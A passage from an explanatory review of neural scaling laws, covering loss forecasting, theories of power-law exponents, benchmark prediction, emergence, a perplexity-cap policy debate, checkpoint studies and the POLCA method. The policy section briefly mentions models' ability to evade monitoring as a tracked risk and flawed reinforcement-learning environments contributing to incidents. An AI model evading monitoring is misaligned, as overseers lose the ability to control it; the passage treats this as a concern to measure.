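Bu and colleagues fitted the law to models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion weights, and it then matched the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-weight model to within 0.5%. The average error was 0.16%, compared with 0.71% and 1.06% for the normalizations used in the two earlier studies. The sizes of the weights, measured over the whole network or most of its parts, followed their own shared curves.

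The largest test used published data on MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion weights. Bu and colleagues fitted the shape of the loss curve to Microsoft's much smaller models and the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints, and took the final loss from Microsoft's own scaling law. Across a roughly 130-fold gap in compute, the forecast was wrong by 0.34% on average and by less than 0.3% at the end. This is impressive, but percentages of the total loss make errors look small because training can't remove most of that loss. By Microsoft's formula, only about 0.11 of a final loss of about 0.80 is reducible, so an error of 0.3% of the total is about 2% of the reducible part. Bu and colleagues also made the forecast after the run had finished.

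### When a run leaves the curve

A shared curve can be used to check a run as well as to predict its final loss, because it shows what a healthy run should look like. Bergsma and colleagues noticed the training loss of a 1.8-billion-weight model rising after about 90% of its run. When they compared it with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-weight model, they saw that it had begun to drift away at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical bug in the loss calculation that appeared only when the program processed data in batches of certain sizes. They fixed it and restarted from before the drift, and the run followed the curve again.

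Without the reference curve, they might have looked for the problem in the data from the last tenth of training. This was an intervention in Biderman and colleagues' sense, though the curve showed only when the trouble started, and people had to find out what it was. A run can also depart from its curve when nothing is wrong. Larger models in the same family did so late in training because their loss on the training text fell faster than expected, while their loss on other text stayed close to the prediction.

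Developers can also use the curves to choose settings with less compute. Bergsma and colleagues briefly trained several large models with different amounts of weight decay, and used a small model's curve to extrapolate each one's final loss. They could pick a nearly optimal setting after 30% of training at 1.7 billion weights and after 10% at 3.3 billion. Simply picking the run with the lowest loss so far worked at 3.3 billion weights but failed at 1.7 billion.

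### Why a power law?

None of this explains why loss follows a power law. Several candidate explanations attribute the exponents to different causes.

One account explains the power law by the dimension of the data. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension d, and a network approximates the right answer by dividing that surface into N patches, then halving the width of the patches takes 2^d times as many. The error therefore falls as a power of N, with an exponent that gets smaller as d grows. The assumption of a smooth surface is plausible for images, but text consists of separate tokens, and it isn't obvious what surface they would lie on.

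Another theory divides what a model learns into separate skills or facts, some needed far more often than others. If the i-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/i^k, and a model learns the n most common ones, the skills it lacks contribute a loss proportional to 1/n^(k−1). With k = 1.35, learning twice as many skills removes about a fifth of this loss. In this theory, as in some others, many small, abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve. Its weakness is that it needs a value for k, and there is no agreed list of a language model's skills to count. Unequal frequencies may not be necessary, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law scaling on synthetic data with no explicit power law in it, such as random walks on graphs.

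Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, look at the model's limited width instead. A layer of width m has only m mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has to represent far more features than that, so the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The squared overlaps between one direction and any m perpendicular ones add up to 1, so a typical squared overlap is about 1/m. If this overlap causes the loss, doubling the width should halve the loss.

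One experiment tested how overlap between features affects the loss, using a small network trained to compress and reconstruct a long list of features. Weight decay controlled the amount of overlap. With little overlap, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the account based on skills. With strong overlap, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width, for a wide range of frequencies, and faster when the frequencies were very unequal. In four families of open language models, the exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, apparently slightly below 1. The overlaps in the models' output layers also shrank roughly as 1/m, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that measurements on the output layer do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would change the width or the feature statistics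 and check whether the measured interference between features predicts the change in loss.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents hardly depend on the data. They expect the reducible loss to contain one term proportional to 1/width, one proportional to 1/depth because layers average out one another's errors, and one proportional to the inverse cube root of training time. They attribute the last term to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, because its gradients shrink as the predictions become confident. The number of weights, N, grows as width squared times depth, so when width and depth grow in proportion, the first two terms together scale as N^(−1/3). The corrected exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, each with a standard error of 0.02, are close to one third. On this view, better data or a better architecture changes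 only the coefficients, such as A and B.

### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They calculated scaling exponents from text for models large enough that only the amount of data limits them.

- Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens with distance as n^(−b). In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to the distance where n^(−b) equals 1/√P, which is n = P^(1/(2b)).
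- Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its minimum by about n^(−g).
- If the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, its excess loss is n^(−g) at that distance, or P^(−g/(2b)).

The exponent is therefore g/(2b), with nothing fitted to the curve of loss against data. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this formula on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by language models, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

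| Corpus | g | b | Predicted exponent | Comparison with trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 95% interval overlaps the prediction when fitted to as many as 10 of the first 12 points |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 95% interval overlaps the prediction with all 8 points |

In a more demanding test, the learning curves for different context lengths coincided after rescaling by g and b, as the theory predicts.

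This is the closest anyone has come to deriving a scaling law from the data, and it partly supplies the summary of natural text that the solvable models lacked. It still requires trained models. Counting can give b, but there are too many possible contexts to get g that way, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of a model trained on the largest sample. Other architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that g is a property of the text. The models effectively used only a few tens of tokens of context, and nobody knows whether the argument holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens.

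The predicted exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 are well below Liu and Gore's one third. The two theories may apply to different situations, since Liu and Gore describe long runs that see most of their text once, and Cagnetta and colleagues describe models short of data. But if the same network were trained on text with different statistics, Cagnetta and colleagues would expect the exponent to change, while Liu and Gore would expect only a new coefficient. The two corpora can't settle this, because the difference between their predicted exponents is only about one and a half times its margin of error. Text generated with widely different values of g and b would be a better test.

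### Changing the recipe

A scaling law describes a series of models built in the same way, but some of its results carry over to other series. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web dataset and on computer code, and again found that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Others have found that better data lowers the best number of tokens per weight.

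The exponents are less stable. With the corrected constants, the reducible loss of the best model falls as compute to the power −0.18, and the exponent for Microsoft's models is almost the same. The exponent was −0.09 in one series of mixture-of-experts models that Bu and colleagues trained with a different optimizer. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because a lower estimate of the irreducible loss moves the fitted exponent closer to zero. Either way, using the exponent from one series to forecast the loss of the other would give badly wrong results.

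A change of settings can also make the forecast wrong without any obvious sign in the small models. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width instead of the maximal update rules, the final losses of their smallest networks barely changed. But the rescaled curves no longer coincided, an earlier sign that results from these networks would not carry over to larger ones.

Developers therefore have to train another series of small models for each new architecture, dataset or optimizer. This is practical because, at a fixed number of tokens per weight, a model a tenth the size needs only a hundredth of the compute. But developers can use the law to compare only recipes that somebody has already tried. Cagnetta and colleagues can estimate the exponent for a new corpus but not the coefficient in front of it. Liu and Gore think only the coefficients change, but they don't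 yet have a theory of them.

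## From loss to benchmark scores

A developer who can forecast a model's loss also wants to know whether the model will solve maths problems or write working code. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and call the tests downstream tasks. Models with lower loss usually score higher, but forecasting how much higher, and on which tasks, is much harder than forecasting the loss.

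### Two ways to forecast a score

The two-stage method goes through the loss. The developer fits one curve from training compute C to loss L, and another from loss to accuracy:

L = E + K/C^γ

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

The first formula is an ordinary scaling law for models with the best split between size and data. The second is an S-shaped logistic curve, where b is the score for guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3, but measured the loss on the correct answers to the test questions instead of on general text.

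The method is attractive because one curve can serve for models of many sizes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note from earlier studies that models of different sizes tend to get the same scores once they reach the same loss. But where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. On a test with four answer choices, b is 0.25 and a is 0.75. If k is 10, a model with a loss of exactly L₀ scores 62.5%, and a model whose loss is 0.02 higher scores 58.8%. An error of 0.02 would be excellent for a loss forecast, but it moves the predicted score by almost four percentage points.

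The direct method skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy to compute with

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A score of 40% with four choices becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. Suppose that ten times the compute halves −ln Q. A model that starts at 0.8% then goes to 9%, 30%, 55%, 74% and 86% with successive tenfold increases, so this simple formula also gives an S-shaped curve.

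Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion weights and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs, all trained on 20 tokens per weight, and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In a comparison with the two-stage method, the direct forecasts were off by an average of 1.96% of the score, while the two-stage forecasts were off by 6.35% with a logistic second stage and 6.67% with a straight line.

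The direct method's advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest. Its error averages 4.72% across individual benchmarks, ranging from 0.55% on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13.43% on LBPP, a coding test. The average is about 1.9% on the six multiple-choice tests, so the comparison may have relied mainly on the easier cases. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage method's errors to mistakes in the first stage that the second stage amplifies. They add that two-stage curves often fit the smaller runs better but still extrapolate worse. In their averages, however, both two-stage versions also fit the smaller runs less well than the direct formula, so part of the problem may be a poor choice of curve.

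They also fitted only runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula can therefore predict how an ability will improve once it has appeared, but is much less useful for predicting when it will appear.

### When smooth progress looks sudden

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. The score stays at chance as model size increases, then rises sharply at some size. Researchers call this emergence, and it would be a serious obstacle to forecasting if the smaller models really contained no sign of the later ability.

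The scoring rule can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token probability p, given that the earlier ones are correct. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per answer token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
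| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

On a test of 100 questions, a model that raises its probability for each correct token from 0.5 to 0.6 will probably score zero or one both times. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the loss by about the same amount but increases the score from about 11 to about 60. The number of fully correct answers would therefore barely change and then jump, even though the probability of each correct token rose steadily.

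Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that apparent emergence can be an artefact of such metrics. If so, developers can make performance predictable by measuring something smoother. The logarithm is a natural choice because −ln(p¹⁰) is ten times −ln p, so if −ln p falls as a power of compute, −ln Q does too, with the same exponent. This may partly explain why the direct formula works, though Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to have a mechanism. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions also need not follow the rule for a single question. For GPT-4, OpenAI had already forecast a similar quantity, the average logarithm of the success rate on coding problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Success on some individual problems still went down as models grew.

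The artefact account depends on p itself rising smoothly. A scaling law for loss doesn't guarantee this, because it describes an average over millions of tokens, and the ten tokens that answer a particular maths question contribute almost nothing to that average. Loss on those tokens could stay flat for a long time and then fall quickly without visibly changing the average. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent" even with other metrics. Krajewski and colleagues cite work by Du and colleagues (2024) that ties some jumps to thresholds in the loss. On that view, a score stays near chance until the loss falls below a certain value, whatever the size of the model.

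The account also doesn't explain why some scores fall as models improve. Since p¹⁰ rises whenever p does, a scoring rule of this kind cannot turn steady progress into a decline. Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while its probability for a wrong answer rises from 0.08 to 0.25, the model now chooses the wrong answer even though it has got better at predicting the right one. Forecasting this requires knowing how both probabilities will change.

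Even where the artefact account is correct, the jump matters to users. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, so a model that goes from 11% to 60% has become useful for a task it used to fail. The developer still has to forecast how much compute it will take for p to reach 0.95. A smoother metric makes that forecast easier, but the artefact account alone does not provide it. The account also doesn't explain why some training seeds can produce a model with an ability and others a model without it.

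### How often the trends are regular

Lourie and colleagues went back to published results on 46 tasks, from models that other researchers had trained. They asked on how many tasks accuracy follows

accuracy = a · e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss on a validation set, text kept out of training, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The formula makes accuracy a straight line when one plots it against e^(cL), which would make extrapolation easy. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. On the other 28, the scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to tell, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

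The choice of validation text also changed the conclusions, even though the models and their benchmark scores stayed the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve of score against loss when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, C4 looked like a much better training set. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama looked better with one validation text and C4 with the other.

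Lourie and colleagues then compared ten of the tasks with results from a separate project, and found that three had clearly different trends. Accuracy on Commonsense QA changed direction in one set of models and rose cleanly in the other. The projects differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project, but the models there covered too narrow a range of losses for one to show. The BoolQ result is weaker evidence against forecasting than the Commonsense QA result, because models with a wider range of losses would have solved the problem.

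Lourie and colleagues got the figure of 39% by testing one family of curves, so the remaining 61% of tasks may still be predictable. They counted a sharp S-shaped rise as irregular because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula because it can produce an S-shape. The same rising curve could therefore count as a failure of prediction in the first study and a successful fit in the second.

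The tasks also differed. The 46 that Lourie and colleagues studied included tests from BIG-Bench, a collection of unusual problems that researchers assembled partly to find the limits of language models. The twelve that Krajewski and colleagues used at Apple were common benchmarks on which the larger models did clearly better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the architecture, the data mixture and the number of tokens per weight fixed in their main test, whereas Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different datasets and by different teams. When Krajewski and colleagues trained another series on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight tasks, but with the same compute, scores on code and maths were no better than chance because C4 contained too little relevant data.

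So the results are compatible. Scores on common tests seem fairly predictable for the next model in a series, but much less so for an arbitrary task or a new training recipe. The Apple test was also a short extrapolation among small models, the largest of which used roughly a fifteenth of the compute of Chinchilla, a 2022 model. A useful next test would be to fit the direct formula to all 46 tasks, including those where small models score at chance, and count how many of the irregular ones it predicts.

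### Training a network to forecast scores

If no single formula fits every task, one alternative is to use a neural network to find the patterns. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, NeuNeu, on the records of 144 published training runs. The runs covered 24 datasets and six model sizes, up to 1 billion weights. The records include each run's scores on 66 tasks at many checkpoints, which gives 9,504 curves of accuracy over time.

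NeuNeu forecasts a range of likely scores at a chosen later point in a training run, using the scores so far and the probabilities that the model being trained currently gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text. Hu and colleagues gave it the scores from the first 20% of each unseen run and compared its forecasts with the scores from the remaining 80%. The average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to each task. The range that should have contained 80% of the true scores contained 77.6% of them, so the uncertainty estimates were about right.

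Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss, which a real developer would have to forecast. But NeuNeu received the first fifth of the scores from the run being predicted, while the logistic curves received none, and this seems to account for much of the difference. A version of NeuNeu given the early scores but no loss had an average error of 2.2 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 5.0 for the logistic curve and 1.9 for the full NeuNeu. Adding the average validation loss made this version worse on eight of ten common benchmarks, while adding the separate token probabilities made it better on all ten.

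This suggests that average loss is a poor summary for predicting benchmark scores. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is moderately good at everything and the other is excellent at common phrases but bad at arithmetic. Hu and colleagues keep the separate probabilities so the network can use these differences.

NeuNeu also did better than the logistic curves on unfamiliar models, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and a 7-billion-weight Olmo model that isn't a pure transformer. On these models, the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large as on new seeds of familiar models. In Hu and colleagues' tests, NeuNeu correctly predicted which configuration would end up with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the logistic curves. That would help a developer decide which of several runs to continue.

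By the standards of Biderman and colleagues, this is real progress on prediction but very little on explanation. NeuNeu has 19.5 million weights of its own, and nobody can tell from them why one model's scores will level out while another's keep rising. The logistic curve is less accurate, but researchers can test and reject the claim behind it, that a task's score depends only on the loss. NeuNeu also works only once a training run has started, so it can't forecast the effect of a dataset that nobody has trained on yet. A developer could use it to predict that a score will stall, but would have to find out separately what to change.

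### What post-training can reach

These forecasts are for models that have only been pretrained. People mostly use models after post-training, which can raise some scores a great deal. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines what score developers can reach from a given amount of pretraining compute with the post-training methods of the time.

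Their data came from thousands of open models on public leaderboards, plus about 2,400 that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute, placed so that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below it. Fitting the curve to the best score at each level would have made it depend on a few outliers. The table gives this boundary at 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than twice the compute used to train Chinchilla.

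| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 82.8% | some drift in the earliest period |
| BBH | varied hard problems | 70.0% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 53.9% | rising |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | stable |
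| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | stable |

To test whether the boundaries hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them on models from the next, up to March 2025. On the four stable tasks, between 96% and 100% of the newer models fell below the boundary, close to the intended 98%. On the mathematics test, more of the newer models exceeded the boundary because post-training for mathematics was improving. A forecast of mathematics scores from compute alone would have been too low, and its error would have grown with time.

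Post-training matters more for some tasks than others. On MMLU-Pro, models were already close to the boundary after pretraining, but on mathematics and instruction-following they were far below it. The boundary also rose more regularly with compute than the scores of pretrained models did. A pretrained model with more compute sometimes scored lower than one with less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts the score a model could reach more reliably than its score straight after pretraining.

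The evidence for this is fairly modest. Averaged over tasks and periods, the S-shaped boundary missed its intended coverage by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute and used one score for every model. The tests also stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models had covered, so they show that a boundary can hold for several months, but not that it extends to larger models. And since the boundary reflects what developers have managed so far, a new method could raise it at any time. It is therefore better treated as a low estimate when judging how dangerous a model might become.

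### Perplexity as a limit on AI

The connection between loss and ability became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up.

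Perplexity is useful for setting limits on models because it has remained informative while models have saturated many benchmarks. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity also accounts for better pretraining methods, which let developers reach the same loss with less compute. Companies can use scaling laws to estimate before a large training run whether the model would cross the perplexity limit.

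Pretraining loss is a limited guide to what the finished model can do. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked there that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart's scale.

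Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He released Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit, the main one being that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

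Those are a few chosen models from one company. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of the effect from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained version. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened without any improvement in perplexity.

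If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would. Companies under a cap would put more effort into post-training, which could make progress faster than the estimate. But post-training might also run out of easy gains without better pretrained models.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A less extreme trick would be to train a model to put half of its probability on a meaningless token, which a program then removes from the output. The loss would rise by ln 2, or 0.69, and the perplexity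 would double, but users would see the same text. By comparison, the corrected scaling law puts the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla at only 0.026. An auditor would catch either trick quickly. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that have an innocent explanation, such as a new tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token.

Honest companies would also have trouble comparing their numbers. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 500 tokens and the other into 400. Their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. Ivanov corrected for this, and a shared standard could do the same. The choice of test text is a harder problem, because Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text could reverse which of two training sets appeared better. In Ivanov's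 data, however, web text, code and a mixture of other material all gave much the same overall result, so a broad enough collection may be adequate.

The third drawback is that a limit would change companies' incentives. If it covers only pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier for alignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Drawing on Kaplan's reply, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues similarly argue that unused improvements would pile up, and a company that broke the limit could advance very quickly.

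Pachocki anticipated part of this criticism, acknowledging in the original proposal that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, misses advances outside pretraining and isn't tied to tests that people could act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as one part of a larger set of rules with a competent outside judge. This seems reasonable, because a limit that slows only part of the progress can still gain some time, so long as nobody treats it as a limit on capability.

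Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but developers can't yet forecast them from small runs the way they can forecast loss. A company would generally have to train a new model to find out whether it exceeds a limit on its ability to evade monitoring.

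## What saved checkpoints show

A loss curve or benchmark score gives one number for each point in training. To find out what a model learned between two points, researchers load the saved checkpoints and measure, for example, which word patterns the model relies on, what its attention heads do, or how the loss behaves around the current weights. If someone has published the checkpoints, researchers can do this without training a model.

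### Public checkpoint suites

The best-known suite is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. It has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text. Each size has 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights, ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

The original suite had only one run at each size, so researchers could not tell whether a pattern was general or specific to one seed. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine more runs at each of the five sizes up to 410 million weights. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and how the training program mixes documents into batches.

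The OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, trained for much longer than Pythia, but their published checkpoints start later. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares three models of about a billion weights. The first checkpoint after the start of training comes at 2 million tokens for Pythia 1B, 2 billion for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Much of the early learning observed in Pythia happens before 2 billion tokens, so the published OLMo checkpoints can't show it.

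Wide gaps between checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden. Many attention heads in trained language models attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is. In OLMo 1B, the share of such heads rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in Xu's sample, which Xu calls a sharp transition. But those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's training, so the change may have been gradual.

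### Simple statistics first

Researchers have used checkpoints to test for simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. One way to define "simple" is by how many input values a statistic combines. The average brightness of a pixel involves one value at a time, a covariance involves two, and higher-order statistics involve three or more.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) derives the order in which a single neuron learns the statistics of its inputs when it is trained to separate two classes. The neuron's weights first point along m, the difference between the class means. They then turn towards Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance within the classes, and only later respond to higher-order statistics. For example, if the class means differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated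 inputs, and the second input has four times the variance of the first, the two weights are equal at first, and later the weight on the less noisy input becomes four times the other.

This calculation doesn't extend easily even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues studied larger ones by experiment. They made imitations of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In the crudest, each class had the same means and covariances as the real one but was otherwise random. A ResNet18 trained on it classified real photographs as well as one trained on the real images, but only for about the first 50 steps. With two more realistic imitations, made by image generators, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The matches ended in the same order for a network already trained on another image collection, so random starting weights can't be the whole explanation.

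Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested saved checkpoints on altered ones. For example, they edited pictures of airplanes as little as possible to make their means and covariances match those of trucks. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned over 40% of such images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% by chance. Later checkpoints made this error much less often.

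The same idea works for text. If we code each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, the average of the "York" entry is the frequency of "York". The average product of the "New" entry at one position and the "York" entry at the next is the frequency of "New York". Belrose and colleagues proved that this correspondence holds in general, so the frequencies of single tokens and pairs are equivalent to means and covariances.

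They then generated random text with either the right token frequencies or the right token-pair frequencies. Pythia's loss on both kinds fell quickly, reached a low between steps 64 and 256, and then rose until about step 1,000. The low came earlier for the text that matched only single-token frequencies. The random seed made very little difference. In the larger models, the loss later fell again, probably because they had learned to pick up the random text's pattern from earlier in the same passage.

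Biderman and colleagues cite two more recent results that agree with this. Michaelov and colleagues (2025) found that the predictions of language models of several architectures and sizes follow the frequencies of single words very early in training, then of pairs, then of triples. Chang and Bergen (2025) found that a small subnetwork for predicting pairs forms early. The bias also appears in image generators, according to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026).

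The evidence for images is weaker for statistics of higher order than covariances. Refinetti and colleagues point out that their realistic imitations probably got some third-order statistics wrong, yet networks trained on them kept pace with networks trained on the real images for a thousand steps or more. The networks may therefore use only part of each higher-order statistic, and it is unclear which part. The forecast is also imprecise, because it implies that a model will learn common pairs before common triples but not the step at which it will learn either.

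"Simplicity bias" can also refer to spectral bias, a separate claim that networks learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. This claim concerns the function a network computes rather than the statistics of its data. The function can stay simple while the network uses more and more complex statistics, as in the single-neuron example, where the boundary between the classes stays a straight line throughout. Biderman and colleagues wonder whether both biases come from a preference for frequent patterns, because natural data might contain many patterns that are simple in both senses. Nobody seems to have tested this.

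OpenFold, an open reproduction of the protein-structure prediction network AlphaFold2, seems to learn the three spatial dimensions one after another, which fits neither theory neatly. Early in training, its predictions look roughly like the final prediction flattened onto a line, and later onto a plane, each chosen to preserve as much of the shape as possible. This looks a lot like a deep linear network learning its strongest mode first, but OpenFold is not linear. It is still unknown whether any existing theory could have predicted the result.

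### Breakthroughs under a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve may hide many small, abrupt steps, as some theories of scaling laws assume. Researchers who suspect that a model learns a particular skill can test for it at every checkpoint. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding skills that nobody thought to test.

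POLCA splits the loss in two ways, by example and by direction in the space of weights. Suppose the weights move by Δθ between two checkpoints, and b is a direction of length 1. The part of the change in example x's loss that comes from movement along b is approximately

(b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ) + ½h (b · Δθ)²

where h is the curvature of that example's loss along b. The method then has three steps:

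- At regular intervals during training, find the directions in which the loss curves most, each perpendicular to those already chosen.
- For every example and every direction, add up these changes over the run. This gives one loss curve per example per direction.
- Along each direction, group the examples whose curves have a similar shape.

Training tends to oscillate along directions of high curvature, as it does at the edge of stability. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore drop any direction along which the average loss rises over the run.

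The first test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the ones, tens, hundreds and thousands places, but not the digits that required a carry. Only 51% of the digits in the purest group involved a carry, compared with 97% in the purest POLCA group. By step 1,000 the average loss was nearly flat, but 36% of the POLCA groups had their breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

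The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it makes a separate grouping for each direction and so has many more chances to produce one very pure group. Still, a group along the second direction alone was 90% carries, which would be hard to get by luck.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that were items in a list, apparently because the model was learning to tell the two apart.

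A person chose the final labels for these groups after looking at typical examples, so they are less objective than the carry result. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and repeated calculations of curvature, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models. It would be useful to developers mainly because it could reveal an ability nobody was looking for, though only after the model has acquired it.

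### Counting the ways to be nearly right

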